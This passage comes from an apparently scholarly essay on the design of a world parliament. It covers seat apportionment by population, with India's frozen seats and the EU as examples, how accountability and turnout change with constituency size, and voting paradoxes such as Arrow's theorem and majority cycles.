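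This argument depends on people voting independently, as if each were tossing a coin. If they did, the two sides in India would typically finish about 31,000 votes apart out of 1.48 billion, and nearly every national vote would be almost tied. But people in the same country share news, parties and economic interests, so large groups vote alike and most results are not nearly so close. The political scientists and statisticians Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi studied real elections and found that a country's votes should be roughly proportional to its population raised to the power of 0.9. India would then have nearly 1,200 times Malta's votes instead of 51 times, which is much closer to strict proportionality.

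Penrose's method also loses its purpose if members from the same country vote differently, as supporters of a world parliament hope they will. His weights suit a council where each government casts a single vote, such as the Council of the European Union. Sweden and later Poland proposed them for that council, but the other governments did not agree. For an elected parliament whose members vote as individuals, there is a much stronger case that seats in proportion to population treat people equally.

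### Unequal seats in the United Nations and the European Union

The United Nations General Assembly gives each of its 193 member states one vote. It decides important questions by a two-thirds majority, so if every state voted, 129 could carry a decision. The 129 least populous members have about 720 million people, or less than 9 per cent of humanity. The 65 smallest, with about 1 per cent, could block a decision all the others supported. States tolerate this partly because most of the Assembly's resolutions are only recommendations. They would be far less likely to accept the same rule in a body that could tax them.

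The European Parliament makes binding law, and the European Union's treaties require it to use degressive proportionality, which gives larger countries more seats but fewer per person. The treaties also set a minimum of 6 seats and a maximum of 96 for each country. Germany has 96, or one for about every 870,000 people. Malta has 6, or one for about every 95,000, so it has about nine times as many seats per person as Germany.

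Germany's Federal Constitutional Court objected to this inequality in 2009, when it ruled on the Lisbon Treaty, which gave the European Parliament more power. The judges calculated that a German member then represented about 857,000 people and a Maltese member about 67,000. They concluded that the Parliament represented the separate peoples of the member states, not a single European people with equal votes. They still allowed Germany to ratify the treaty, because the Union remained an association of sovereign states and national parliaments supplied much of its democratic legitimacy. They held that if the Union became a federal state, its elections would have to meet the standard of equality required of a state.

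Under the court's reasoning, a world parliament could give small countries extra seats as long as states stayed sovereign and kept most of their powers. Those seats would become harder to justify as the parliament became more like a real government. But small countries would then want them most, because the parliament could do them the most harm.

### India's frozen seats

Countries would have to revise their shares of seats as populations change. India has struggled to do this for fifty years. Its constitution originally required lower-house seats to be redivided among the states after every census. In 1976, Parliament froze each state's share based on the 1971 census, so that states would not lose seats for slowing their population growth. In 2001, it extended the freeze until the first census after 2026.

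Birth rates fell much earlier in the south than in parts of the north, so the states' frozen shares of seats now differ widely from their shares of the population. By official projections, Bihar in the north has about 3.3 million people per seat and Kerala in the south has about 1.8 million, so a Bihari has little more than half as much representation as a Keralan.

An earlier bill on the question failed in April 2026. In December, both houses of Parliament passed a constitutional amendment that raises the maximum size of the lower house from 550 seats to 850 and keeps each state's share of seats frozen until 2051. The table shows the effect of the expected growth from 543 seats to 815 if every state gained seats at the same rate.

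| | People per seat with 543 seats | People per seat with 815 seats |
|---|---|---|
| All of India | 2.7 million | 1.8 million |
| Bihar | 3.3 million | 2.2 million |
| Kerala | 1.8 million | 1.2 million |

If the house reached its new maximum of 850, the average constituency would shrink to about 1.7 million people, but the inequality between states would stay the same. Bihar would have 60 of the states' 815 seats and Kerala 30. If the states shared those seats by their present populations instead, Bihar would have about 75 and Kerala about 20.

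Supporters of the freeze argue that the southern states lowered their birth rates as the national government asked, and that cutting their share of seats would punish them for it. They also point out that the south pays a large part of India's taxes, and they fear that a bloc of Hindi-speaking northern states could govern without the south. Opponents reply that citizens of one country should have equal votes. A young woman in Bihar had no say in how many children her grandparents' generation had, yet her vote will count for less than a Keralan's until she is middle-aged. The gap will probably widen, since Bihar's population is still growing much faster than Kerala's.

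Both arguments have merit. The southern states mainly worry about being outvoted on language, taxes and spending, and India could protect them through a stronger upper house or by leaving more of those decisions to the states. Unequal votes protect them only indirectly, and make the votes of some of the poorest people in the country count for less.

After both houses approve a constitutional amendment, it needs the president's assent. If the amendment changes the states' representation in Parliament, at least half of the state legislatures must ratify it before the president assents. The lower house still has 543 members.

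A world parliament would have the same problem on a larger scale. Africa has about 19 per cent of the world's people today, and the United Nations expects it to have about a quarter by 2050, while Europe's population shrinks. If countries divided the seats by population now and then froze their shares, an African in 2050 would have about 60 per cent as much representation as a European.

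## Whether accountability falls as constituencies grow

In a world parliament of 1,000 members, each member would answer to an average of 8.3 million people. Brutus thought voters could not control a representative they shared with so many strangers. Political scientists have since tested his claim in places ranging from villages to countries, and larger size seems to weaken some parts of accountability and strengthen others.

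### What voters have to do

To hold their member to account for her vote on a carbon tax, constituents have to learn how she voted, judge whether she was right, have someone better to vote for, and then vote her out.

In a town of 10,000, people may hear how their member voted from the member herself or from somebody who knows her. In a world constituency of 8.3 million, few people could. But news costs about the same to produce however many people read it, so a large constituency can support journalism that a town cannot. A $100,000 investigation would cost $10 per person in the town and just over a cent per person in the world constituency. However, a world chamber would have a thousand or more members, and reporters would probably follow the party leaders and ignore most of the others.

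A representative is harder to judge when her constituents want different things, because a vote against the miners' wishes may be what the delta farmers asked for. Members of a large chamber can also avoid blame more easily. If a tax the miners oppose passes by 40 votes, every member who supported it can truthfully tell them that it would have passed without her vote.

As Madison expected, large constituencies contain more good candidates. They also have more groups with a reason to back one, but reaching voters is expensive. One leaflet at 50 cents per voter costs $5,000 in an electorate of 10,000 and $2.5 million in a constituency of 8.3 million people, where roughly 5 million might vote. A challenger without a party or rich supporters would struggle to pay for that. Voters also need parties to change what the body does, because replacing one member out of 1,000 has very little effect.

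The political scientists Gerring and Veenendaal (2020), in *Representativeness*, a chapter of their book *Population and Politics*, add that politicians have less to gain from serving constituents well in larger constituencies. Suppose a member helps 500 farmers claim compensation after a flood, and all of them vote for her out of gratitude. They make up 10 per cent of an electorate of 5,000 but only 0.01 per cent of an electorate of 5 million, where she would win more votes by spending the time on television appearances. Bribing voters one at a time is less worthwhile in a large electorate for the same reason.

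### Rational ignorance

Voters also need a reason to find out what their member did. Somin's point is that they have little, because one vote hardly ever changes the result. The idea goes back to the American economist Anthony Downs in 1957, and economists call it rational ignorance. If people learn less as their votes become less likely to change the result, voters in a world election should know less than voters in any smaller one.

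The model behind Penrose's voting weights treats each vote as a coin toss. In that model, the chance that one vote decides the result is about √(2/(πN)) for N voters, or roughly 1 in 125 with 10,000 voters and 1 in 89,000 with 5 billion.

These figures are too high, because real elections are rarely as close as a series of coin tosses. Even a slight lean towards one side lowers them sharply if everyone knows its size. If each voter had a 51 per cent chance of voting yes, the chance of casting the deciding vote would drop to about 0.1 per cent among 10,000 people and to practically zero among 5 million.

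A more realistic model treats the lean as uncertain. Suppose forecasters expect an even split, but their errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of five percentage points. The chance that one vote decides the result is then about 8 divided by N, where 8 is the approximate height of the curve at an even split.

| Number of voters | Chance if everyone tosses a coin | Chance if the lean is uncertain |
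|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 125 | 1 in 1,250 |
| 5 million | 1 in 2,800 | 1 in 630,000 |
| 5 billion | 1 in 89,000 | 1 in 630 million |

If the forecast were 60 to 40, the chances in the last column would be smaller by a further factor of about seven. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) found that American and European election results fit the pattern in the last column better than the coin-toss pattern.

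But rational ignorance can arise in small electorates too. Suppose the better side's victory is worth $1,000 to a voter. Among 10,000 voters, her vote is worth about 80 cents to her, which is already too little to justify an evening's reading. Among 5 million, it is worth about a sixth of a cent. A purely selfish voter would be about as ignorant in either electorate. Since many people do follow politics, they must have other reasons, such as interest, habit or a sense of duty, and those reasons need not weaken as the electorate grows.

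### Voting for other people's sake

Concern for others may be one reason people vote in large electorates. In *Voting as a Rational Choice* (2007), Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan point out that a larger electorate reduces each voter's chance of deciding the result but increases the number of people the result affects. For someone who votes to benefit others, the two changes cancel out.

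Suppose the better side would make every person $50 better off, and 60 per cent of the population votes. With N voters there are N/0.6 people, so the expected benefit of one vote to everybody together is

8/N × N/0.6 × $50 ≈ $670

N cancels out, so the answer is the same for a town and for the world. An altruist therefore has as much reason to vote in a world election, and to learn enough to vote well, as in a local one.

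The result depends on whom she cares about. If she cares only about her fellow citizens, the expected benefit is still $670 in a national election. In a worldwide vote, it falls to about $120 if she is Indian and about 3 cents if she is an Icelander, because her compatriots are a smaller share of the people affected. Most people probably care about foreigners somewhat, but less than about their compatriots. A conscientious voter would also have to find out what would help people in places she has never seen, so learning would take her more effort even if the expected benefit stayed the same.

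### Contact, trust and feeling represented

Gerring and Veenendaal combined several datasets with evidence from very small states. They found that in larger communities, people have less direct contact with politicians and trust them less, and politicians resemble the population less closely. They were less sure whether politicians' policies also match voters' views less well, which is hard to study. The match between policies and views matters most to the miners and farmers, who may never want to meet their member but want her to vote their way.

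The United States Senate gives a useful comparison, because Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000 people, has as many senators as California, with nearly 40 million. Frances Lee and Bruce Oppenheimer reported in *Sizing Up the Senate* (1999) that people in less populous states had more contact with their senators. House districts are too similar in size for such a wide comparison.

People who never meet their representatives may still feel well represented. Charron, Fernández-Albertos and Lapuente (2012), in *Small is Different*, analysed election surveys from about 40 countries between 2001 and 2007, controlling for age, education, employment, national income and other factors. People in populous countries were about as satisfied with democracy as people in small ones, and about as likely to say that elections made parties represent voters' views. They had somewhat less faith that voting affects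 what happens, with each tenfold increase in population lowering the average answer by at most a fifth of a point on a five-point scale.

The surveys did suggest a sharper divide between winners and losers in large countries, where satisfaction with democracy depended more on whether people shared the government's ideology than it did in small countries. Charron and colleagues think governments of large, varied populations find it hard to satisfy everyone and so concentrate on their own supporters. The pattern did not appear on every measure. Where it holds, average satisfaction can stay the same while the miners feel abandoned and supporters of the carbon tax feel better represented.

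### Denmark's merged municipalities

Comparisons between small and large towns may not isolate the effect of size, because people who like to know their councillors may choose to live in small towns. Denmark provided a better test in 2007, when its government cut the number of municipalities from about 270 to 98. The average population rose from about 20,000 to 55,000, but some municipalities did not merge and could be compared with those that did.

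Lassen and Serritzlew (2011), in *Jurisdiction Size and Local Democracy*, used surveys from before and after the reform to compare changes in merged municipalities with changes in the others. The surveys measured internal political efficacy, which is people's belief that they can understand politics and take part in it. National events would have affected both groups, so any extra change in the merged municipalities probably came from the mergers. The mergers reduced efficacy by a sizeable amount, which Lassen and Serritzlew attributed to the larger size.

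Later surveys cast doubt on that conclusion. *Democratic recovery after municipal reforms* (Christensen, Houlberg and colleagues, 2022) used four surveys from 2001 to 2021, with about 17,000 respondents in total. The mergers at first lowered satisfaction with democracy, political trust and people's sense of being well informed. Fourteen years after the reform, these effects had almost disappeared, although the merged municipalities were still as large. Christensen and colleagues concluded that people had reacted to the upheaval of the reform, not to size itself. In Switzerland, where residents usually take part in the decision to merge, mergers did not reduce trust even at first.

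Danes may simply have got used to having less influence, in which case their answers would recover even if their control over the council did not. But the original study was some of the best evidence that size itself does harm, and that evidence is much weaker if the harm fades while the size stays the same.

The mergers' effect on turnout was less clear. Bhatti and Hansen, in *Voter turnout and municipal amalgamations*, found some evidence that turnout rose in merged municipalities in the short term, and only limited evidence that it fell later. The evidence of a fall was stronger when they accounted for how drastic each merger was.

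Size can also change what a council does for reasons that have little to do with accountability. *Reassessing the Impact of Local Control* (2025) uses the Danish mergers to question whether small local governments cause housing shortages by responding too readily to residents who oppose new building, as scholars have often claimed. It argues that small municipalities have a stronger incentive to permit housing because they gain tax revenue from it, so a larger electorate could lead to tighter restrictions. Permitting more housing would make small councils more responsive only if their voters wanted it.

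### Turnout in towns, countries and Europe

Nearly all the research that Gerring and Veenendaal (2020) review in *Participation* finds that people in larger communities take less part in politics and feel less able to influence it. We would expect lower participation if people in large electorates feel that voting is pointless.

Cancela and Geys (2016), in *Explaining Voter Turnout*, collected 185 studies that compared turnout across places. Of these, 79 tested the effect of population size, most of them several times with different data or methods. Turnout was significantly lower where populations were larger in 53 per cent of the tests, but the result depended heavily on the kind of election.

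| Result of test | Local and regional elections | National elections |
|---|---|---|
| Lower turnout in larger populations | 70% | 45% |
| Higher turnout in larger populations | about 1% | about 12% |
| No significant difference | about 29% | about 43% |

Cancela and Geys explain the difference by the chance of casting a decisive vote. In a small town, voters may think they have some chance of changing the result, and that chance varies noticeably between towns. In national elections it is close to zero everywhere, so a larger population has little further effect on turnout. If this explanation is right, a world election would not lose many more voters through size alone.

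The percentages are only weak evidence that the effect levels off, however, because they show how often researchers found a statistically significant effect, not how large it was. A study of 80 countries is also less likely to detect an effect than a study of 500 towns, even if the effect is equally strong in both. Still, turnout does not collapse in the largest democracies. About 66 per cent of India's registered voters took part in 2024, compared with fewer than half of Swiss voters in 2023.

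Elections above the national level can draw fewer voters than national ones. Turnout in European Parliament elections fell from 62 per cent in 1979 to less than 43 per cent in 2014, then recovered to about 51 per cent in 2019 and 2024. In Germany, about 65 per cent voted in the European election of 2024 and more than 82 per cent in the national election eight months later. Size can hardly be the main reason, since India has a larger electorate and higher turnout. The political scientists Karlheinz Reif and Hermann Schmitt called European elections "second-order" in 1980, meaning that voters think less is at stake in them than in national ones.

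Voters who expect little from an election have little reason to learn about it, and in the European case more knowledge might not help much. Sara Hobolt and James Tilley argue in *Blaming Europe?* (2014) that even voters who know what the European Union is responsible for cannot easily punish it, because European elections do not give them a recognisable government to remove. A world parliament that chose and dismissed its own executive would avoid this problem, but an advisory assembly like the one Falk and Strauss wanted as a first step would not.

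Holding world and national elections on the same day might raise turnout. Of the tests that Cancela and Geys counted for local and regional elections, 89 per cent found higher turnout when another election took place at the same time. But people who came to choose a national government might still know nothing about their world member, so a shared election day would improve turnout more than accountability.

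### When small constituencies work badly

Even voters who know their representative personally have limited means of holding her to account if no challenger can defeat her. Barbados has small constituencies, with one member of its lower house for roughly every 9,400 people, but a single party won all 30 seats in 2018 and again in 2022. In both elections, voters elected no opposition members to question the government.

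Gerring, Palmer and colleagues (2015) found in *Demography and Democracy* that larger constituencies tend to have closer contests. The election results they used date from the eighteenth century onwards and cover 88 countries, nearly 80,000 districts and more than 400,000 contests.

Part of the effect is arithmetic. If a miners' party has 70 per cent of the vote in one district and a farmers' party has 70 per cent in another of equal size, merging the two produces an even race. If the same party leads in both, its share of the merged vote is the average of its two shares, so merging cannot increase the leading party's average advantage. Gerring and Veenendaal (2020), in *Contestation*, think larger districts also have more potential challengers and more varied populations.

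In small constituencies, personal contact can turn into patronage, with politicians trading jobs and favours for votes. In a very small country, a minister may control many of the jobs and have a good idea of which families oppose him. In his review of *Population and Politics*, the political scientist Carsten Anckar reports that larger places have less vote-buying and better organised parties, and that the leaders of large countries spend less time in office. Veenendaal carried out nearly 200 interviews in the smallest states for the book. Anckar cautions that too many of its comparisons within countries come from the United States.

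In *Scaling democracy*, Kuhn found a similar contrast in the Netherlands, Italy, Norway and Switzerland, where she observed and surveyed two municipalities in each country. People in the smaller municipalities met politicians more often and shared friends and acquaintances with them, which could lead to an exchange of favours. They also paid more attention to candidates' personal qualities, while people in the larger ones relied more on party programmes. People in a constituency of 8.3 million can also judge a party programme without knowing the candidate.

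Political participation does not always fall as populations grow. According to Poliscidata's *Does Bigger Mean Better?*, research by Miguel Carreras and Shaun Bowler found more participation in larger urban neighbourhoods in Brazil, Mexico, Peru and Chile. This may be due more to city organisations and networks than to the size of the electorate, so it is weak evidence about a world constituency.

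It is unclear whether large places are better governed overall. Charron and colleagues cite American studies that found better government in more populous states and localities, perhaps because they have more money and more qualified staff. But in their own comparison of more than 100 European regions, people in smaller regions rated their public services more highly. *How Scale Matters* (2020), the last chapter of Gerring and Veenendaal's book, treats size as a trade-off between participation and competition, and between personal ties and formal institutions. The book finds no link between a country's population and how democratic it is, which is what we would expect if the gains and losses roughly balanced.

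### From a Danish town to a world constituency

The average merged Danish municipality has about 55,000 people, so a world constituency of 8.3 million would be 150 times as large. Some existing constituencies are larger still. Each of California's senators represents nearly five times as many people, and Indonesia elects its president in a single national vote in which well over 100 million people take part. But an electorate drawn from all of the world's 8.3 billion people would be new.

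Voters in a constituency the size of an American district already have little personal contact with their representative and little chance of deciding an election, so they lose little more of either as it grows. The accountability gained from closer elections probably levels off too, because once a constituency contains a fair cross-section of opinion, adding more people with the same mixture of views does not make its elections closer.

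Organising voters keeps getting harder as the electorate grows, because a campaign has to win over more people. Television and the internet make each voter cheaper to reach, but a world campaign would also need parties and news media that worked in dozens of languages. Indian parties manage something like this, though within one country. Dividing the world into smaller constituencies would make it cheaper to run for one seat, but people who wanted to repeal the carbon tax would still have to win a majority in the chamber.

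## Whether conflicting values can be combined into one decision

A vote on whether to repeal a carbon tax has only two options, so unless the vote is tied, a majority gets what it wants. With three or more options, there may be none that a majority prefers to all the others.

Suppose a world chamber of 1,000 members has to choose one use for the revenue from the tax. Its members form three blocs.

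| Bloc | Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delta | 350 | Sea defences | Retraining | Cash for everyone |
| Mining | 330 | Retraining | Cash for everyone | Sea defences |
| Port | 320 | Cash for everyone | Sea defences | Retraining |

The chamber prefers sea defences to retraining by 670 votes to 330, and retraining to cash by 680 to 320, but it also prefers cash to sea defences by 650 to 350. The majority's preferences form a cycle, even though every member has a consistent ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, discovered this problem in 1785.

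In a cycle, the order of voting decides the result. If the chamber first compares sea defences with retraining, sea defences win and then lose to cash. A chair who wanted retraining would start with cash against sea defences, because cash would win and then lose to retraining.

### Arrow's theorem

The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble goes well beyond majority voting. He asked for a method of turning people's rankings into one collective ranking, and set conditions that look modest. In plain words, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives them as follows:

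- The method works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preferences always prevail whatever the others want.
- The collective ranking of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With more than two options, no method meets all five conditions. The theorem applies to a committee of three as much as to 8.3 billion people, so it is not an argument about size. Some people, following the political scientist William Riker, conclude from it that government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion. If they are right, that conclusion holds for Iceland as well as for the world.

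A chamber can avoid the theorem's result by giving up one of the conditions. The Borda count, for example, gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second place. Sea defences would win with 1,020 points, against 1,010 for retraining and 970 for cash. This breaks the last condition, because the ranking of sea defences and retraining now depends partly on where people put cash. The Borda count also rewards dishonest voting. If 51 mining members pretended to like cash best, it would win with 1,021 points, a result the miners prefer to sea defences.

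Members could also grade the options, which would show how strongly they felt. Arrow ignored strength of feeling because he saw no meaningful way to compare it between people. For example, a miner and a delta farmer may both give their favourite option ten out of ten but not care equally.

The most useful way out is to stop requiring the method to handle every possible set of rankings. If the chamber is choosing only the tax rate, each member probably has a favourite rate and likes other rates less the further they are from it. The Scottish economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting then produces no cycle, at least with an odd number of voters. The winner is the median member's favourite rate, with as many members wanting a higher rate as a lower one. Members don't have to agree on the rate for this to work, but they do have to see the question as one of more or less. Discussion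 sometimes brings people closer to seeing it that way, according to research by Christian List and others that the encyclopedia cites.

### What size and variety do

If people ranked three options at random, the chance of a cycle would be 5.6 per cent with three voters, and it would level off at about 8.8 per cent as the electorate grew. The number of options matters more than the number of voters. With ten options and a very large electorate, the chance that no option beats all the others would be about 49 per cent.

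Real people do not rank options at random, and a large population can make a clear winner more likely. *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem* (2020) models an electorate in which voters tend to agree with each other. If that tendency is strong enough, the chance that one of three options beats both of the others approaches 100 per cent as the electorate grows. But a population divided into three blocs like the ones in the chamber will produce a cycle whether it has 1,000 people or 8.3 billion.

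Differences of opinion therefore matter more than population size, and some kinds of difference are much worse than others. Three opinions about how to spend tax revenue can be enough to cause a voting cycle, even though a thousand opinions about the tax rate cause none.

### Majority votes that lead almost anywhere

Cycles are much harder to avoid when the chamber decides several things at once, because somebody can nearly always propose a new combination that a majority prefers. Suppose the tax raises $300 billion a year and the chamber begins by spending $100 billion on each bloc's constituents. Each bloc votes for any change that gives its constituents more, and any two blocs make a majority.

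| Vote | Blocs in favour | Delta | Mining | Port | Wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | $100bn | $100bn | $100bn | $0 |
| 1 | Delta and mining | $150bn | $150bn | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | Delta and port | $200bn | $0 | $100bn | $0 |
| 3 | Mining and port | $0 | $50bn | $150bn | $100bn |
| 4 | Delta and mining | $10bn | $60bn | $0 | $230bn |

A majority gains at every step, yet after four votes every bloc is worse off than it was at the start.

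*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) proved that when a group votes on several issues, a series of majority votes can generally lead from almost any combination of policies to almost any other, including ones that everybody likes less than the starting combination. The proof needs only weak assumptions about what people want. In theory, someone who controlled the agenda could therefore get the group to adopt almost any combination of policies.

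In exceptional cases, one policy is stable, meaning that no majority would replace it with anything else. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2026) prove in *On accessibility of the core in mutidimensional spatial majority voting situations* that a finite series of majority votes can reach such a policy from any starting point, assuming an even number of voters who each prefer policies closer to their own ideal. But under these assumptions, a stable policy exists only if the voters can be paired so that the two members of each pair want to move policy in exactly opposite directions from it. In a real chamber, one member's change of mind could break this pattern.

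McKelvey's result shows that a path exists, but members would follow it only if they voted without looking ahead. The mining bloc might refuse the first deal if it foresaw the last one. Legislatures also have committees that decide which proposals reach a vote, and parties that keep their bargains because they will need each other again. These practices are probably why legislatures' decisions rarely shift as far as the theorem allows, and a new world parliament would have to develop them.

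### When a 64 per cent majority is enough

A higher voting threshold can also stop cycles. In the three-way cycle over the tax revenue, the majorities were 670, 680 and 650, which average two-thirds of the chamber. They could not have averaged more, because each member can be on the winning side of at most two of the three comparisons. If a proposal needed more than two-thirds to beat another, at least one of these majorities would fall short. *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules* (2018) gives the general threshold as (k − 1)/k for k options, which is 90 per cent for ten options.

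A much lower threshold works if people's opinions are similar enough. Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, showed that a 64 per cent majority then removes all cycles, however many issues there are. People can still disagree a lot, but roughly speaking, their opinions have to spread smoothly around a centre without splitting into separate clusters.

In the simplest case, opinions are spread evenly over a region with no holes or dents, and everyone prefers the proposal closer to her own ideal. In a vote between two proposals, the supporters of each are then separated by a straight line, or by a flat surface if there are more than two issues.

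The mathematician Branko Grünbaum found how uneven such a cut can be if it passes through the region's centre of gravity, which is the average opinion. *Grünbaum's inequality for sections* (2017) describes his result as a lower bound on the volume of either part. With n issues, the larger part contains at most this share of the people:

1 − (n/(n + 1))ⁿ

For two issues, the worst shape is a triangle. A line through its centre parallel to one side cuts off a smaller triangle with sides two-thirds as long. This smaller triangle has four-ninths of the area, which leaves five-ninths, or 55.6 per cent, on the other side of the line.

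If a proposal wins more than this share of the vote, the average opinion must lie on its supporters' side of the cut. A person with average views would therefore prefer it too. Since one person's preferences don't form a cycle, the chamber's decisions can't either.

Crès and Ünver (2005), in *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models*, describe the opposite extreme. Three equal groups hold positions on two issues that form the corners of a triangle, and nobody holds a position elsewhere in it. Any compromise inside the triangle can lose to a policy slightly nearer one of its sides, because the two groups at the ends of that side both prefer the change. If people were spread throughout the triangle, fewer would support the same move, because many would already be near the compromise.

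| Number of issues | Threshold if opinion is evenly spread | Threshold with equal, separate clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 75% |
| 10 | 61.4% | 90.9% |
| Very many | 63.2% | Close to 100% |

If opinion is densest in the middle and thins out smoothly, the threshold can be slightly higher than the middle column shows for the same number of issues, but it stays below 64 per cent. For a world parliament, it therefore matters most whether humanity's opinions are closer to filling the whole triangle or to clustering in its three corners.

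Ideology can help by tying issues together. Research by Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal, which Crès and Ünver cite, found that two dimensions have nearly always explained more than 80 per cent of the variation in members' votes in the United States Congress. Crès and Ünver prove that if a few ideologies link many issues at random, even the clustered case almost certainly has a policy that a simple majority would keep. Real links are not random, though, and a few ideologies may not be enough. Explaining how French parties split over the European constitution in 2005 took three dimensions (left and right, national sovereignty, and religion), and a world parliament could easily need more.

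### People who lose every vote

When majorities cycle, the losers of one vote have some hope of winning a later one. In the four votes on the $300 billion, the bloc that lost one vote was always on the winning side of the next, because it could offer one of the winners a better deal. Stable majorities make government more predictable, but they can keep the same people on the losing side for decades.

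Suppose the chamber takes ten votes and 60 per cent of the world's people win each time. If they are always the same 60 per cent, the other 40 per cent, about 3.3 billion people, lose all ten. If the winners are instead a new random 60 per cent in each vote, the chance that a given person loses all ten is 0.4 to the power of ten, or about 1 in 10,000, which amounts to about 870,000 people. The average person wins six votes out of ten in both cases, so average satisfaction might not show the difference.

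Occasional independent voting does not help the minority much. If everyone has a 10 per cent chance of breaking with their bloc on each of ten votes, the larger bloc still wins every time, and about 35 per cent of the smaller bloc lose all ten.

In an Oxford University Press case study, Christiano writes that persistent minorities are likely in a global assembly. The world's regions contain distinct ethnic and cultural groups, which face different problems and sometimes have little to do with each other. He fears that one or more regions could lose nearly every vote, leaving strangers largely in control of their people's lives. The assembly would then lack legitimacy in an important way, even if every election were fair.

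Asia has nearly 60 per cent of the world's people, so it could win every vote under simple majority rule if its representatives voted together. But Asia includes India and Pakistan, Japan and China, and Saudi Arabia and Iran, whose representatives seem unlikely to agree on everything.

Christiano acknowledges that groups that always lose at home might find allies abroad and become part of a majority, which is Madison's argument about factions applied on a larger scale. He also notes that democracies have protected minorities, with mixed success, by requiring agreement among groups or leaving some decisions to local assemblies. He doubts that these protections would work as well globally, because parties and associations that cross borders are weak and people would be represented mostly by their states.

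### How representatives and states divide in practice

The European Parliament is the best evidence that representatives can divide by party more than by country. In *Democratic Politics in the European Parliament* (2007), Simon Hix, Abdul Noury and Gérard Roland studied some 15,000 recorded votes between 1979 and 2004. They measured unity on a scale from 0, where a group splits evenly between yes, no and abstention, to 1, where everyone votes the same way. In the parliament of 1999 to 2004, the two largest party groups scored around 0.9, equivalent to about 93 of every 100 members voting together. Members from the same country scored much lower. Party unity had grown as the Parliament gained power, and most divisions were between left and right. In their review *Empowerment of the European Parliament* (2013), Hix and Bjørn Høyland found the same main division in later research.

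Members of the European Parliament still put national interests ahead of party when their country has a lot at stake. In 2001, a law to make company takeovers easier failed in a 273 to 273 tie after nearly all the German members voted against it, regardless of party. This would probably happen more often in a world parliament, because its members' countries would differ far more in wealth and in what they had to lose.

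States in the UN General Assembly form more lasting alignments. *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data* (Michael Bailey, Anton Strezhnev and Erik Voeten, 2017) places every state on a single scale for each year, based on its votes. It uses resolutions that came up repeatedly to distinguish changes in a state's position from changes in what the Assembly was voting on. The scale mainly reflects how far a state supports the US-led international order. During the Cold War the main division was between East and West, and since then it has been largely between Western countries and much of the developing world.

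Some of the world's strongest states are among those most often outvoted in the UN General Assembly. Since 1992, the Assembly has called almost every year for an end to the American embargo on Cuba, and in 2023 it did so by 187 votes to 2. The United States could ignore that result, but rich Western countries could not ignore a parliament with the power to tax. They would have good reason to stay out of one unless they had some protection.

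Governments cast the votes in the UN General Assembly, whereas directly elected members from the same country could vote against each other, as they do in the European Parliament. But the European Parliament's members come from democracies with similar party systems, and we do not know whether a Nigerian socialist and a Korean socialist would vote together as often as a Spanish and a Danish one do. The most likely result is that members would vote with their party on most questions and with their country or region on the ones they care about most.

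### When elections become unstable

Conflicting values can also distort the election of a single representative. *Negative Representation and Instability in Democratic Elections* (Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam, 2018) calls an election unstable if a tiny change in voters' opinions can cause a large change in the winner's opinions.

In their model, voters fall into two camps on a line from left to right. Two candidates choose positions to maximise their chances of winning, and people who are far from both candidates tend not to vote. The result depends on one measure of polarisation:

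J = Δ²/(a² + σ²)

Here Δ is half the distance between the centres of the two camps, σ is the spread of opinion within each camp, and a is how far a candidate can be from voters before those voters start to lose interest. With camps of equal size, the winner stands midway between them as long as J is no more than 1. When J is above 1, candidates do better by getting their own supporters to vote than by appealing to the centre.

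If a and σ are both 1 and the centres of the two camps are 2 units apart, J is 0.5 and the winner stands in the middle. If the centres are 4 units apart, J rises to 2 and the winner stands about 96 per cent of the way from the middle to the centre of one camp. A slight change in turnout or in the size of the camps determines which camp that is.

The model also produces what Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam call negative representation, in which a shift in people's opinions moves the election result in the opposite direction. If left-wing voters move further left, some may stop voting for a centre-left candidate. Candidates then have less reason to seek their votes, and the winner's position moves to the right.

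Every unstable election involves negative representation. The proof assumes little more than that if everyone's opinion shifts by the same amount, so does the result. Suppose one voter's tiny move to the right would swing the result far to the right. Now imagine that she stays put and everyone else moves left by the same tiny amount. The pattern of opinion is the same as if she had moved right, only slightly further left, so the result still swings far to the right, even though everyone who moved went left.

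The evidence from real elections is weaker than the proof. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam used B. Dan Wood's data on polarising words in American party platforms from 1944 to 2012. The parties appear to diverge in the 1970s, much as the model predicts. But they also changed how they chose presidential candidates in the early 1970s, which could also explain the divergence. The model allows for this explanation, because elections can be unstable even when everyone votes if each party's members simply choose the nominee they like best.

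A directly elected world president would be the most exposed to this problem, because a single result would cover everybody. In a parliament with proportional representation, both camps would win seats, and a small change in votes would change the outcome in only a few seats. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam recommend policies that raise turnout, which would give candidates more reason to seek votes in the centre.

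### The price of protecting minorities

A supermajority rule is the simplest protection for minorities. If the same 600 members always oppose the same 400, a 64 per cent threshold stops the 600 from passing anything the 400 reject. But it does not help the 400 pass laws of their own, so a minority that needs change gains little. If there is no carbon tax yet, the rule protects the miners but does not help the delta farmers, who face flooding, to pass one.

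Schwartzberg (2014) challenges the common belief that supermajority rules are needed for stability and to protect minorities. American history gives her some support. For decades, southern senators used the Senate's supermajority rule for ending debate to block civil rights laws, so a rule that protected one minority helped it to oppress another. Supermajority rules can also shift power from the median voter to more extreme ones. Kwiek (2012) shows this in *Repeated Voting with Complete Information*, which models a committee that keeps voting until one of two options gets enough support, while delay hurts every member.

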